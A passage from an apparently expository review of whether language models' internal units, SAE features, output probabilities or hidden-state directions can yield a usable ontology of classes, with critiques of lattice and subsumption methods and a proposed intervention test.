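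Starting from the units instead gave better results. Zhang and colleagues placed one unit below another if at least 70 per cent of the tokens that activated the first also activated the second. They had a language model write a rule for each unit in a pair, then tested on new tokens whether the first was a kind of the second. When the upper unit was active on less than 1 per cent of tokens, 70 per cent of 40 pairs passed. For example, units for Reuters and CNN lay under a unit for news media. When the upper unit was active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, only 3 per cent passed, and 87 per cent of the lower units were under units this broad. So some of the hierarchy is sensible, but an engineer would have to discard most of it before using it.

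Meets of units can express classes that no single unit does. The researchers studied 120 pairs of units that were active together far more often than expected by chance. For 37 pairs, a short rule described the tokens that activated both units well, with an F1 score above 0.7 on new tokens. One unit responded to names such as Mesopotamia and Pompeii and another to words such as "archaic" and "vintage", and their meet contained words about ancient times. The meet of a unit for forms of "add" and a unit for verbs of sorting contained verbs such as "insert" and "delete". Rules seldom worked for the tokens that activated one unit but not the other. This is a drawback for an ontology, which needs such classes to express "birds that are not robins".

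A good description of a meet does not reliably identify it. Zhang and colleagues took the rule for each of the 37 meets, collected all the tokens that fitted it, and looked for the smallest unit that covered them. In 24 cases, they found a third, much larger unit, and about half of those they checked had an unrelated meaning. For example, one meet had a description about farming, but the search led to a unit for everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese. In such cases, an engineer who identified classes by their descriptions would retrieve a different class from the one they had put into the ontology.

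### Lattices without labelled units

Two other studies build lattices from a language model without using its neurons or SAE units. Xiong and Staab (2025, *From Tokens to Lattices*) used only the output probabilities of BERT models, which fill in missing words. They gave the models sentences such as "The ___ is an animal that can ___", with one blank completed, and recorded the probability of each candidate for the other. They took the average or the highest of each candidate's probabilities across several sentences, converted the results to yes or no with a cut-off, and built the lattice from the resulting table.

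They tested facts about the official languages of countries and regions, the behaviour of animals, and the symptoms of diseases. BERT-base ranked a correct answer first in 75 per cent of cases for languages, but in only 8 per cent for animals. The researchers suggest that facts about official languages are more common in Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training text. In deciding which formal concepts an object belongs to, the best F1 scores were 0.71 for languages, 0.65 for animals and 0.61 for diseases. The disease score came from a version of BERT trained on biomedical text.

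The lattice for languages includes a formal concept for places where people speak both German and French, such as Switzerland and Luxembourg. Nobody had to define this class in advance, but formal concepts have no names, so someone has to name them afterwards. A false sentence such as "the penguin can fly" also gets a cross if the model assigns it a probability above the cut-off.

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, used directions in the models' last hidden layer instead. Xiong used GPT-4o to choose attributes such as "can fly" and mark which WordNet classes have them. For each attribute, Xiong fitted a direction and a threshold that separated the classes with the attribute from those without it. A class such as "bird" corresponds to the region where the activation passes the threshold for every attribute of birds.

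Xiong tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on animals, plants, food, events and cognition. The fitted directions recovered the attributes with F1 scores between 70 and 83 per cent, compared with 45 to 50 for random ones. To predict subsumption, Xiong gave each class a profile $\pi$, which records how far it points along each attribute's direction, and scored how well class $A$ fits into class $B$:

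$$\text{Inclusion}(A \sqsubseteq B) = \frac{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))\,\sigma(\pi_A(m))}{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))}$$

Here $m$ runs over the attributes, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\phi(x) = \log(1+e^x)$. The score is high when $A$ is strong on the attributes that matter most for $B$. Predictions based on it matched WordNet's subsumptions with F1 scores between 57 and 77 per cent.

This is good evidence that the hidden states contain information about classes, but the score doesn't behave like subsumption. The profiles have length 1, so no score can exceed $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, even for "robins are robins". The score isn't transitive either. Suppose three classes have the two-attribute profiles (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). The score is 0.62 for including the first in the second and 0.67 for the second in the third, but only 0.58 for the first in the third. With a cut-off of 0.6, both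 premises would pass and the conclusion would fail.

The joins and meets have similar problems. The terms closest to the join of "sparrow" and "robin" include sensible ones like "avian" and "songbird", but also "beak" and "nest", which are associated with birds but aren't classes of them. The meet should be empty, because no bird is both a sparrow and a robin, but the terms closest to it include "sparrow", "robin", "warbler" and "finch". Xiong defines the meet by all the attributes of both classes, but the scoring formula takes the lower of the two values for each attribute. This keeps what the classes have in common, so the formula finds songbirds in general.

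### Is there a single inventory of units?

SAEs trained on the same model find different units when researchers change the SAE's size or the number of active units. Patrick Leask and colleagues raise this problem in a 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. If the units depend on these choices, no list of them is the model's own inventory of classes.

Zhang and colleagues compared SAEs with about 4,000 and 65,000 units that had the same average number of active units. The tokens covered by one letter's unit in the small SAE were spread over a median of 579 units in the large one, which together covered about three quarters of them. The number of active units matters as much as the SAE's size. When 40 units were active at a time in the large SAE, a broader unit was active on 41 per cent of the tokens that activated a narrower one. This rose to 91 per cent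 with 160 active units and 99 per cent with 640, but at 640 the broader unit was active on at least half the tokens of nearly nine different letters. So the same model can seem to have no hierarchy, a good one, or units too broad to mean anything, depending on a setting the researcher chose.

One reply is that the inventories describe the same thing at different levels of detail. If so, the broad units of the small SAEs should contain the fragments found by the large ones. Zhang and colleagues placed 269,580 units from all 36 SAEs in a single lattice, which shows that researchers can compare the inventories. But the lattice doesn't show that the broad units contain the fragments, because any collection of sets can be ordered by inclusion. The fragments for a typical letter were also already missing a quarter of the tokens.

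Matryoshka SAEs address the objection by training several levels of detail together, so that adding narrow units doesn't make the broad ones disappear. Grandien and colleagues found that the version with nested inventories reduced absorption but learned mostly abstract units, without clear differences in generality between parents and children. Repeating the training from different random starting points produced hierarchies of similar size and depth. This is reassuring, but hierarchies of the same size could still contain different classes.

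Another reply is to go back to neurons, since a model has the same neurons whatever tools a researcher uses. But a class may need several neurons, and researchers would then have to choose how to group them, so the classes would still depend on researchers' choices.

Engineers would probably worry less about this dispute than interpretability researchers do. Two engineers can write different ontologies of birds that are both correct and useful, because an ontology needs true statements and sound derivations, not a unique list of classes. The objection is therefore a minor problem for the idea that units could supply a usable ontology, but a much more serious one for the claim that a particular list is the ontology the model reasons with. To support that claim, a researcher would have to show that intervening on the units on that list, and not on an equally good alternative set, changes the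 model's conclusions as the ontology predicts.

### Asking the model to write the ontology

For someone who only wants an ontology of birds, it is easier to ask a language model to write one in a formal language and give it to a reasoner than to label units. Such a language can express that two names mean the same class, that two classes are disjoint, and that birds hatch from eggs. Every subsumption in it is exact by definition, so subsumptions can be chained. Kartáč and colleagues divided the work in the same way between a language model and a theorem prover.

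The reasoner can check whether the statements contradict one another, but not whether they are true of the world. Suppose the model writes that every bird flies, every penguin is a bird and no penguin flies. The reasoner derives that the class of penguins can't have any members, which alerts the engineer to the mistake. But an ontology in which every robin is a fish is consistent if it doesn't also imply that some robin is not a fish, so someone who knows about birds still has to read it.

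A written ontology is also very weak evidence of what happens inside the model, which may not use its own statements when it answers questions. The models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested would probably write that penguins are birds, but that statement would not show how similarity influences their answers.

The routes differ in what they can establish about the model's internals:

| Route | What success establishes | What it leaves open |
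|---|---|---|
| Comparing when SAE units are active | Some units are active on nested sets of inputs | Whether one unit affects another, and whether the model uses either |
| Fitting directions to known attributes | The hidden states contain enough information to recover the attributes | Whether the model uses these directions |
| Building a lattice from output probabilities | The model connects objects with attributes in its answers | Where and how it does so |
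| Having the model write an ontology | The model can produce consistent statements about the classes | Whether its other answers depend on them |

A written ontology could be more informative if it is used to make predictions. Suppose a model has written the statements about robins, birds, animals and fish. The reasoner lists what follows from them and records which conclusions depend on the statement that robins are birds. A researcher then replaces the model's representation of "bird" with its representation of "fish" while the model processes a question about robins. If the written ontology describes how the model infers, the answers that depend on robins being birds should change, including the answer to whether a robin can be a fish, and the other answers should stay the same.
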